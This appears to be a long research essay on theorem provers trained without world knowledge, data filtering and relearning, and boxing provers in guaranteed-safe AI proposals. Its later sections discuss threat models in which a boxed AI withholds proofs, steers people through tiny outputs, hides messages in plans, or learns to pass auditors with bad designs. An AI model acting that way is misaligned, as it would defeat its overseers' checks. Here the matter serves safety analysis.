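The hardest problem AlphaProof solved was the last one of the 2024 Olympiad, which only five contestants solved. For each of its three solutions that year, AlphaProof trained for another two to three days on variants of the problem, most of which Gemini wrote.

The general language models of 2026 were trained on a far wider range of text, including physics, history and fiction. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to produce OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It implies, for example, that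 a standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, is off by at most 1.1 million.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, and that several proof checkers accepted it. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that this version had passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts that Claude worked with Alpöge, who steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion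 late in the argument.

| Prover | What it learned from | Hardest result | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | axioms of one subject | (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 | 288 GPU-hours for all the main runs |
| Ota and colleagues' prover | three axioms and one rule | 9 of 30 textbook logic problems | up to 8.6 million search steps |
| AlphaGeometry | theorems from random diagrams | 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems | 100 million theorems |
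| AlphaProof | code, mathematical text, human proofs and translated problems | the hardest problem of the 2024 Olympiad | about 180,000 TPU-days, including translation |
| OpenAI's agents | general text | blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force | about 10,000 agents for 88 hours |
| Claude, with Alpöge | general text | the Riemann hypothesis | a proof of 17 million lines |

The table does not isolate the effect of human text, because the systems lower down also had far larger networks and more computing power.

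### How much does reading help?

The clearest measurement comes from Polu and Sutskever's *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020). They pretrained networks of the same size on different amounts of text, trained them on Metamath's library of about 38,000 proofs, and tested them on about a thousand theorems whose proofs they had held back.

| Reading before the formal library | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
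|---|---|---|
| none | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| web text | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| web text, then code | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| web text, then mathematical text and code | 34.8% | 42.6% |

The networks in the top row were formal-only provers. The larger one scored 11 percentage points lower than a network of the same size that was first trained on text. For the smaller one the gap was only about 6 points, so the gap may grow with size. Most of the larger network's gain came from ordinary web text, but that text came first and there was much more of it (260 billion tokens, followed by 16 billion tokens of other text). Web text also contains some mathematics. Polu and Sutskever concede that much of what the networks gained may have been shallow, such as familiarity with syntax.

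More search can make up for some of this. The best 700-million-parameter network, trained on all the data and then on its own proof attempts, scored 47.3% with 4 tries per theorem and 56.5% with 32. A formal-only prover might gain a similar amount from the extra tries, but the experiments didn't test this.

Pretraining on human text doesn't always help a prover. *LIME* (2021) compared several kinds of pretraining for a network that later worked on steps of Isabelle proofs. Pretraining on English-to-German translation made the network worse at this. Pretraining on another formal library helped, but simple synthetic tasks with symbols helped considerably more and took a fortieth of the computation. As with the bracket languages, some of the benefit of human text may be a general habit that a network could learn from other data.

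In geometry, the benefit of first training on human mathematics disappears with enough formal data. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* compares two networks of about 3 billion parameters, one of which had this earlier training. It made fewer errors at the start, but after 200 billion tokens of geometry both networks had the same error rate, and they solved equally many Olympiad problems. Earlier training on text can still reduce the number of geometry examples needed. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a general language model that learned from 13,000 geometry examples, rather than 300 million, and solved 44 of the 50 problems.

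Human text can also help while a prover is working on a theorem. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), a language model turns an informal proof into a formal outline, and an automated prover fills the gaps. The system proved more theorems with informal proofs than without them, even when another language model wrote the proofs. Apparently a plan in prose helps even if no person wrote it, although every model involved had learned from human prose.

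### Which quantity should you differentiate?

Percentages like these don't show what the text contributes, but definitions are probably part of it. Minimo and the prover by Ota and colleagues can't introduce definitions, so they would have to spell out "has no divisors except 1 and itself" every time they mentioned a prime. The text probably also helps a prover identify which lemmas matter, since mathematicians tend to name the results they use often and explain what they are good for.

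Physics supplies a third kind of help. Take the equation for an orbit, r″ = −μ r / |r|³, and suppose that a prover has to show that a slow enough body never escapes. A physicist would immediately write down the energy per unit of mass, ½|r′|² − μ/|r|. Its derivative is

r′ · r″ + μ (r · r′) / |r|³

and substituting the equation for r″ gives zero, so the energy never changes. If it is negative, |r| can never exceed μ divided by the size of the energy. The calculation takes two lines once someone has thought of the right quantity. A formal-only prover would have to find it by search or come across it in a library, where it might be just one of many expressions with a zero derivative.

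Physics also has a connection with the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the points where a certain function equals zero. In 1972 Hugh Montgomery showed his formula for the spacing of these zeros to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it from the study of random matrices, which physicists had developed to describe the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. A formal library could include the theorems about random matrices without mentioning nuclei, but without physics, mathematicians might have had no reason to prove them so early. It is hard to tell from 17 million lines of Lean whether such ideas helped Claude.

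### What AlphaZero learned from the rules of chess

Go programs once depended on human games too. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to imitate strong human players. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from the rules alone, and after three days of training it beat the earlier version by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero then used the same method for chess and shogi.

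AlphaZero's network also developed concepts that people recognise. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether they could use a simple formula to detect human chess concepts, such as king safety, in the network's internal activity. For many concepts, this became possible only as training progressed. The network's implicit values for the pieces also moved towards the ones beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns.

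In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that people did not already have. They looked for patterns that could be taught to another network and that rarely appear in human games. Four leading grandmasters practised on positions that illustrated these patterns, and all four then did better on new positions. Four players is a small sample, but the result suggests that self-play had produced ideas, all of them about chess, that were new to top players.

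Mathematics lacks several things that made this possible. In chess, a copy of the player is always an equally strong opponent, so practice stays difficult without anyone planning it. A prover needs a source of suitable theorems. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes STP, a 2025 system that adds a conjecturer to invent harder problems as the prover improves. But *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to narrow to a few topics, even when it starts from varied examples. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) notes the same drift towards artificial complexity that affected Minimo.

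A chess player also chooses from a short list of legal moves, whereas a proof may need an expression that appears nowhere in the problem. To prove 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath, for example, the prover has to come up with the intermediate expression 4 + 1. I think the most important difference is that AlphaZero could leave its concepts in its weights, so it never had to define king safety to act on it. A prover has to write its argument down, so a new concept shortens its proofs only if the prover states it as a definition or a lemma.

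### A matter of principle or of effort?

Proving a theorem requires no facts about the physical world. Given only the axioms, a program that lists all formal proofs in order of length will eventually prove every theorem, including the Riemann hypothesis if it is provable. In principle, then, a prover without world knowledge is limited only by computation, but the search could take more than any computer will ever manage. A more useful question is whether a practical method could find good definitions and lemmas without human guidance.

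One reason to doubt that a prover can become strong without world knowledge is that people didn't develop mathematics that way. Minimo's last conjectures look a lot like the degeneration von Neumann expected in a field cut off from experience, and more computing power would not obviously fix a conjecturer that has learned to make statements longer. AlphaGeometry is the main success of generated data, but its designers already knew which rules and constructions were worth having.

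However, hardly anyone has tried to train a prover without world knowledge at scale. AlphaProof's main training used more than six thousand times as many processor-hours as all of Minimo's main runs combined, and on faster processors. Each of Minimo's runs produced a thousand conjectures, while AlphaZero played tens of millions of games of chess. Chen and Li prove that if theorems are well enough connected, a conjecturer that moves at random between related ones is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. They also propose a way to keep the conjectures diverse. Their assumptions may not hold for all of mathematics, and many of the theorems could be dull. But Ota and colleagues' prover has already found lemmas that helped a much larger model.

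Lack of effort seems the better explanation for why provers without world knowledge haven't become stronger, mainly because the objections concern particular training methods and the experiments so far have been tiny. Laboratories have little reason to pay for larger experiments while general models are doing so well.

A formal-only prover could learn definitions and lemmas from a library, as Polu and Sutskever's networks did, instead of starting from the axioms. Mathlib, the Stacks Project library and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis total about 35 million lines, or 700 million tokens at 20 tokens per line. Polu and Sutskever's networks trained on about a billion tokens, but Metamath proofs are several times as long as Lean proofs of the same mathematics, so the Lean libraries probably contain more mathematics. They are still less than a four-hundredth of the text that AlphaProof was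 first trained on. The most informative experiment would be to train a prover of AlphaProof's size only on these libraries and formal problems from a generator, and see how many fewer Olympiad problems it solves than AlphaProof.

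## How long does a model stay ignorant once it meets the missing facts?

A formal-only prover could come across facts about the world after its training, for example in the specifications that engineers ask it to verify. Nobody has published a test of how quickly a strong prover would learn from such facts. The closest experiments use language models that lack part of the usual training data, such as text about dangerous biology, hacking or anything after 1930.

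### Two readings of 24,453 documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They used 24,453 documents on related biology as a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge. A language model listed the technical terms in these documents, and a program deleted every training document that contained two or more of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of the remaining text, and another model of the same design on unfiltered text.

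The standard test of this knowledge has four answers per question, but always picking the longest one scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added a version in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on it, and their scores on other subjects were not noticeably lower.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing material, going through the 24,453 documents twice. After 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the models still lacked much of the knowledge. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such method scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid its effect, but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

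The later training used 305 million tokens, equivalent to some 2,500 novels. That is less than 1% of the text deleted from the main phase alone, which was about 42 billion tokens if the deleted documents were of average length. The result is therefore weaker evidence of durable ignorance than the number of novels suggests. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred can easily run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, and note that the stand-in documents and their tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

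Putting the facts in the prompt worked much faster than extra training. A language model wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. A few hundred words were enough for one question, while 305 million tokens of training had not reliably taught the models the whole subject. The abstracts did not make the models experts, since they only had to find the answer in the text. When the researchers combined the extra training with the abstracts, none of their defences worked.

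### Catching up with a twin

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much training a filtered model needs before it performs as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The models learn from proteins, written as strings with one letter per amino acid, and the filtered ones had seen no proteins from viruses. Once trained on viral proteins, the filtered models with 8 and 35 million parameters caught up by the first check, after 500 steps. Larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, needed more computation.

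*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found a similar trend for medical text. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on medical exam questions, and the gap between them and models trained on unfiltered data widened with scale.

A large unfiltered model knows more than a small one, so its filtered twin has more to catch up on. A large filtered model that lags far behind its twin therefore doesn't show that large models learn slowly. Suppose the large unfiltered model scores 80 on some test and the small one scores 50. A large filtered model that has reached 60 is still well behind its twin, but it already knows more than a small filtered model that has caught up completely. For safety, it would be more useful to know how much exposure a model needs before it can do a particular dangerous thing, which these comparisons do not measure.

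Training that actively suppresses a subject can keep a model ignorant for longer than filtering the subject out of its data. *DETER* (2026) studies models whose training suppresses medical ability from early on. At 521 million parameters, the largest size, these models needed nearly fourteen times as much medical text to catch up as models that had learned medicine and then been made to forget it with a method called RMU. Filtered models needed about as little as the RMU models. A formal-only prover would be like the filtered models, since nothing in its training would work against learning physics.

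This seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who found that the effect of filtering lasts more than ten times as long as that of methods applied to finished models. Part of the explanation may be that *DETER* measures how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions. A model whose knowledge was only suppressed might answer questions again long before it predicts every sentence as well as it once did. The two studies also covered different subjects and used models of very different sizes.

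### Hacking without hacking lessons

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model with downloadable weights. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during its later training. The company traced this to security-related material in the general training data and to security exercises in the trial-and-error phase. For the public version, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

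Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. It was given the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to use the flaw to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. With three attempts per task, a version trained on all the data solved 90.5% and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

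Removing the security data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still gained 47.7 percentage points over K3, about five sixths of the full version's 57.2-point gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than security data. General coding practice is the obvious candidate, because finding a flaw in a program largely means understanding the program better than the people who wrote it.

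The comparison is weaker evidence about models that start out ignorant. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The test also put the source code in the prompt. A hacker can work out from source code that a program writes past the end of a list, but a biologist can't work out by reasoning alone which mutations appeared in a particular experiment.

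O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. In earlier studies, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

Mathematics is an extreme case, because a model can derive a missing theorem without being shown it again. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes testing a model's capacity for discovery by making it forget a result and everything that leads to it, then seeing whether it can derive the result again from basic tools, with Lean checking the proof. The same test would be pointless for the mass of the electron, which can't be derived from axioms.

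### Python for a reader from 1930

Training a model only on old text leaves out far more than a single subject. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Digital computers did not exist then, so the researchers tested whether models of this kind could learn the programming language Python from a few examples in the prompt.

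The models could write working functions from the examples in their prompts, but only barely. Even with 100 attempts per problem, every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "hfy", and the task was to write the function that reverses it. The model copied the original and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Models of the same design trained on the modern web, which includes code, did far better. The models trained on old text improved slowly with scale.

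This case is nearly the reverse of a formal-only prover, which would know a programming language very well and no English. It suggests that a network can use a few examples of an unfamiliar notation immediately, but can do only a little with them.

Specific events stayed unknown to the model. Levine and colleagues measured how many bits per character it needed to encode short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The number rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise after the cut-off dates of several such models, while a modern model's results stayed fairly flat. Some of the rise may reflect new words rather than new events, since a reader from 1930 has never seen "transistor".

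Levine and colleagues also want to know whether such a model could arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computation. A formal-only prover might arrive at Turing's theory, which is mathematics, but the helicopter depends on facts about air, engines and metal that are in the training data of a model from 1930 and missing from the prover's.

Keeping later facts out of these models has proved difficult. The 13-billion-parameter talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany despite a filter for anachronisms. Such facts can enter through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Luo and colleagues had to strip library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from scanned books, and they mention another historical model that still outputs "Digitized by Google". Mathlib's copyright notices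 would be a similar leak. Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 does not reliably remove later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out.

### Jupiter in two notations

In these experiments, models used facts in the prompt immediately and rebuilt some skills from general ability, but specific facts mostly stayed missing until someone supplied them. All the language models, however, started with a lot of knowledge about the world. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were trained on text about hospitals, animals and chemistry, and even talkie's training text covered gravity and steam engines. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) shows that removing biology with a stricter filter damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment as much as losing 67% of the training compute would, compared with 7% for a weaker filter. A formal-only prover's training data is filtered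 as strictly as possible, so the prover has no neighbouring subjects to build on.

How much this would slow it down depends on the form in which the facts arrive. Suppose that the following line turns up in a Lean file in its prompt:

```
def records : List (ℕ × ℕ) := [(100, 100), (520, 1186)]
```

The pairs give the distances of the Earth and Jupiter from the Sun and their orbital periods, in hundredths of the Earth's values. By Kepler's third law, the cube of the first number should be 100 times the square of the second. For the Earth, both sides are 1,000,000. For Jupiter, they are 140,608,000 and 140,659,600, which differ by less than 0.04%. A prover that had already proved the law as a theorem about inverse-square forces could match it to these two pairs, but a prover without the law would have to select it from countless other formulas that fit two points.

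Even then, it would have learned only that some numbers nearly fit a familiar equation, because nothing in the line indicates that they describe planets.

Now suppose the prompt instead contains the sentence "Jupiter takes 11.86 years to go round the Sun". O'Brien and colleagues' models could use a biology abstract because they could read English. To a formal-only prover, the sentence would be a string of unfamiliar symbols around a number, and its theorems about orbits would not help it work out what "Jupiter" or "years" means.

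The prover would probably need far more text to learn to read than to fill a gap in biology. Luo and colleagues trained their model for more than two passes over 54 billion tokens of old books, and it scored only 43.3% on a set of easy school science questions for which guessing gives about 25%. Scanning errors and out-of-date science explain some of the low score. Even with savings like those from pre-pretraining on brackets, the prover would still need a huge amount of text.

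A model also loses the facts in a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless it keeps training, as AlphaProof did on variants of its Olympiad problems. A prover that did the same with problems about real trains or planets could store some of the facts in its weights, particularly those that shortened its proofs.

The proposed comparison of provers trained with and without theorems about motion could also separate the effect of concepts from the effect of missing language. Both provers would get the two pairs above, followed by 954, which is Saturn's distance on the same scale. They would have to predict the next number, which is about 2,947 by Kepler's law. They would then get the same information as English sentences. If the theorems helped with the pairs but not with the sentences, they would have made astronomy faster to learn only from facts written in a notation the prover can read.

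## What follows for boxing provers in guaranteed-safe AI?

Boxing an AI system means restricting what it can receive and what it can send out. How ignorant a prover is depends on its inputs, and a proof checker checks its outputs. Proposals for safe AI rely on these two protections to very different degrees.

### An oracle that answers in one bit

The Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, one of the most tightly boxed provers, is imaginary. It is named after the standard axioms of set theory and appears at the end of a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob.

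Alice first suggests an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well its designers can give it that goal and no other. Alice then adds precautions one by one. The computer sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon. The AI runs inside three layers of simulation, and nobody tells it about its hardware or humans. Its answers are a few bits long, and their timing is fixed. Bob still objects. Alice wants to ask which of two policies is better for the world, and a system with bad goals could steer people with even a one-bit answer. In Alice's last version, people choose the theorems in advance and the system searches for proofs. A verifier outputs 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and thermite then destroys it.

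Bob agrees that boxing a prover might work. Nobody can check an answer about policies, but a 1 from the verifier means that the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever the system's goals. The system can still withhold a proof, so a 0 means very little. With a hundred theorems, it can influence at most a hundred bits, and only by leaving provable theorems unproved.

Bob now complains that the oracle is useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He works on the theory of AI alignment, where researchers hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want. He guesses that the oracle would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but his own by only a week or a month. An oracle that also suggested theorems would be more useful but would have far more influence over its readers.

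Bob's question is still a good one now that, as Williams reports, the mathematician Levent Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which knows a lot about the world. His complaint is weaker in engineering. Someone who wants to verify a program knows the theorem in advance, namely that the program meets its specification. If people or another AI system have written the program and the specification, the engineers need only one bit from the prover.

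### AI that has never heard of people

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a less extreme idea called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and examine its internal activity to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything else. Without a model of human behaviour, the system should be much worse at tricking people.

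Hubinger doubts that restricting what a model reasons about is enough, because a model that reasons only about its own problems might still create other models that reason about more. Hubinger also expects that the most capable STEM AIs would tend to have goals that conflict with ours, unless their training prevents it. A STEM AI might cure major illnesses, but Hubinger argues that, unlike the other ten proposals, it could not help to align later AI systems, because its safety depends on never reasoning about people. Its inventions might also make it easier for others to build dangerous AI. The claim that it could not help with alignment seems too strong for a prover, since a proof that a neural network keeps a train below a certain speed is useful for safety, and finding it requires no reasoning about people.

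In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant make the case for leaving people out. Their example is an AI system that designs a city's transport network. Its designers test it on invented cities, and the results look good. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these results more if the system had no model of human judgement, because it could not have learned to produce designs that merely look good to us.

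Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and auditors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system has learned what auditors like, and 60% of its bad designs now pass even though the auditors are as careful as before, that probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%.

Their other main argument is about bugs. If a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in the objective of a system that solves puzzles, the system will avoid solving puzzles, but the same mistake in a system that aims at human welfare could be catastrophic. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. Even a perfect theorem prover would not improve anyone's future by itself, and they admit that it isn't obvious how to use a system that knows nothing about people.

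Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, debated this with Garrabrant in a conversation published in 2021. By then Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had become that they make a system harder to supervise. Inspectors might learn to tell a system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people, but telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones could be hopeless.

Shah thought that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task. A physics system would need to know little about people even if they had trained it, though Shah conceded that feedback on its reasoning, rather than its results, would teach it a good deal more about them. Shah still wanted that feedback because without it a system might reach the right answers by strange and dangerous methods. Learning from people how to reason also seemed far easier than learning from scratch. Shah accepted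 that a STEM AI somewhat more capable than people would be fairly safe, but found a vastly more capable one more frightening than a system that people had supervised closely. If the vastly more capable AI sought more resources, it would have a reason to learn about people, and it might learn very quickly.

Garrabrant and Shah both thought the plan was unlikely to work. Garrabrant still wanted more research on it because no other plan looked good either, while Shah preferred to improve methods that AI developers were likely to use anyway.

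### Could it work out that there is a world?

People on an online forum have argued about whether an AI trained on pure mathematics could discover the physical world. One side held that the system need not know the world exists, because nobody can deduce this from first principles. A critic replied that we can't yet secure computers against other people, let alone against something more capable, and that developers would have to log in to inspect and debug the system, while anyone who wanted to understand its proofs would have to communicate with it. A defender of the idea agreed that it would not save the world, but thought a slightly superhuman proof assistant would be much safer than a general AI with the same mathematical ability. In a separate discussion of STEM AI, somebody pointed out that the format and range of its problems would reveal something about human technology and psychology,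 so the claim that it learns nothing about us goes too far.

The defenders are right that no theorem implies that there are people or planets, and data that pass the alternate-universe test contain almost no information about either. But the critics are right that a real project has staff, equipment and customers, and each of them can bring in information about the physical world. The two sides mostly disagreed because the defenders had in mind a program that trains on theorems alone and that nobody uses for anything practical, while the critics had in mind a research project meant to produce results.

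### Systems that may know everything

Tegmark and Omohundro assume that future AI systems will have read every human text and will hack, deceive and persuade as well as the best people do, so their defence does not rely on keeping an AI ignorant. Instead, machines would require proofs before acting. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would make only what comes with a proof that it is safe, and computer chips would run only programs that carry proofs. They argue that a computer has finitely many states, so a safety property either has a proof or can fail, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find the failure. This is correct for a finite model, though the proof may be too long for anyone to find. Whether it holds for a real machine also depends on how well the model fits that machine.

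Dalrymple and colleagues likewise base their guarantee on the proof, and mention the prover's ignorance of the outside world only as an advantage of training it on mathematics and computer science. They want such a prover because expert proof-writing is slow and expensive, and a narrow system could do it without raising serious safety concerns. But the claim that it would know little about the outside world is doubtful, since the computer science literature describes real processors, networks and security flaws.

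Dalrymple's plan from 2023, *A list of core AI safety problems*, goes furthest in combining a box with a proof. People first specify what counts as a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. AI systems of roughly human ability help write formal models of the relevant science, from quantum chemistry to the atmosphere. A superintelligent system in a box then searches for a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification, and no plan leaves the box without an adequate proof.

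The plan's score also stops rising once the probability of success reaches, say, 98%. Without this limit, the system could nearly always raise the score slightly by gaining more power. Dalrymple would penalise complicated plans, which leave more room for hidden messages, and run the system deterministically so that it doesn't accidentally learn about its surroundings. In 2023 Dalrymple estimated about a 30% chance that all this would work in time.

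People deliberately give this system a model of physics, but the model should be vague about human behaviour. The table shows what each proposal is meant to keep out.

| Proposal | Knowledge to keep out | Can it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provability oracle | world facts | mostly, if the theorems do not come from practical problems |
| STEM AI | facts about people, and concepts for modelling them | some of the facts, but not the concepts |
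| *Thoughts on Human Models* | the same | only for tasks that hardly involve people |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | none | not needed |
| The prover of Dalrymple and colleagues | most world facts | doubtful, because of what it reads |
| Dalrymple's 2023 plan | details of human behaviour, and facts about the machine's surroundings | largely, if the engineers are careful |

Modelling concepts are the hardest to keep out, because a strong prover can define a game or a differential equation on its own. None of the proposals is designed to exclude learning biases, which would matter only once the prover had some facts about the world. So in practice, an ignorant prover is one that lacks those facts, and it stops being ignorant once someone supplies them.

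### A correct proof and a hot afternoon

The proof check and the prover's ignorance protect against different failures. Suppose a prover shows that no line in a power grid will ever carry more than its limit. The proof is equally good whether or not the prover knows anything about electricity. But the guarantee covers only what is in the model of the grid. Power lines sag as they heat up, so they can safely carry less on a hot afternoon. If the model leaves this out, a blackout could still happen even though the proof is correct.

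An ignorant prover would not help with that mistake or with a bad specification. If someone asks for a timetable in which no train passes a red signal, a timetable with no trains satisfies the request. A prover can find this gap by ordinary search, without knowing what a train is, because the gap is inside the model.

Keeping the prover ignorant helps with things the world model leaves out, such as the engineer who reads the proof or the computer that runs the checker. A prover that knows nothing about people cannot tailor a message to a particular reader, though it might still do damage by accident. This makes ignorance a useful second barrier, but it is hard to measure because nobody has a test that shows what a large network does not know. Proofs are easier to verify, since an engineer can rerun the checker and get the same answer.

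### A model of a power grid

A prover's ignorance is also hardest to preserve where its proofs would be most useful. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, lists balancing an energy grid among the tasks that need mathematical guarantees. To verify a plan for a grid, a prover needs a model of the grid, including the number of power stations, the limits of the lines and the way demand varies. If the model shows demand falling every night and peaking in the early evening, it contains information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant saw the same difficulty in their transport example, because a network for people to use is hard to specify without describing its users. A formal-only prover could therefore start learning about the world from its first practical task.

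Engineers can limit the loss by making the problem more abstract. Suppose that a town uses between 600 and 900 megawatts. Half of this comes from a nearby power station that produces at most 500, and half comes over a line that carries at most 450. If we divide everything by 100 and drop the names, the theorem is that for every x between 6 and 9,

x/2 ≤ 5 and x/2 ≤ 4.5

This is true because x/2 is never more than 4.5. The statement contains nothing about towns, electricity or what the town's inhabitants do each evening. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people in a similar way, by specifying a range of possible behaviour and requiring a proof that covers all of it. Their aim is to keep the model understandable, but this approach also keeps details from the prover. It makes the guarantee stronger too, because the guarantee holds whatever people do within that range.

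The range can't be too wide, though. If demand could jump from 600 to 900 megawatts in an instant, no power station could keep up, and no plan would be provably safe. The engineers would have to add a limit on how fast demand changes, which is one more fact about people. The person or AI system that does the abstracting also has to understand grids, because an error in the abstraction leads to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

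Another option is to use a fresh copy of the prover for each task and delete it afterwards. If each task reveals 20 bits about the world, a prover that remembers everything could collect 20,000 bits from a thousand tasks, while a fresh copy never gets more than 20. But each copy has to start from scratch. Saving useful lemmas in a shared library would avoid some of the repeated work, but the choice of lemmas would carry information from one task to the next.

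The engineers can also keep the output small. If they only want to know whether an existing plan is safe, the checker can read the proof and pass on one bit. If they want the prover to write the plan, the output has to be larger. A timetable that sets each of two power stations to one of 16 levels every half hour takes 2 × 48 × 4 = 384 bits a day. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits, and nobody could read through it for anything unexpected. Small outputs make the prover easier to contain, but they don't keep it ignorant of the physical world. They also prevent people from learning how it reached its answer, and Shah considered that kind of supervision important.

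### ARIA changes course

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, started its Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple. The programme planned to fund a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use its mathematical tools. The agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why ARIA cancelled the selection of that team shortly before applications closed. Over the previous year, every leading general model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Most of the abilities the team was supposed to develop seemed likely to arrive soon anyway, and Dalrymple had already thought the programme would probably choose none of the applicants.

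Nora Ammann, who was directing the programme by May 2026, reports that it moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Large groups of general AI agents would use the tools, and a small group of people would check the agents' output. The programme had also hoped to build international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. Ammann now considers a timely agreement less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between, for example, parts of a power grid.

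Ammann describes the £18 million as money for fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model. The cancelled systems would therefore have been built on models already trained on a wide range of text, so they would not have been ignorant provers. Their cancellation is no evidence that ignorance fails as a safeguard, but it does suggest that the people best placed to build a narrow prover saw little reason to, because general models were becoming so good at proofs.

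With general models, safety depends more on the proof check. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. The plan leaves open how much AI agents can help without people having to trust them blindly.

Dalrymple had meanwhile come to doubt that ignorance is desirable. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad (Dalrymple's online name) discuss the change. Dalrymple now thinks that today's language models are likely to develop good values as they improve. One crucial reason, in Dalrymple's view, is that they learn from all of human literature before they are trained to pursue goals. Dalrymple's example of how training can produce an optimiser with no morals is AlphaZero, which learned only from the rules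 of its games. But Dalrymple had suggested in *Side-channels* that people may feel safe from even an arbitrarily strong AlphaZero because self-play reveals nothing about us.

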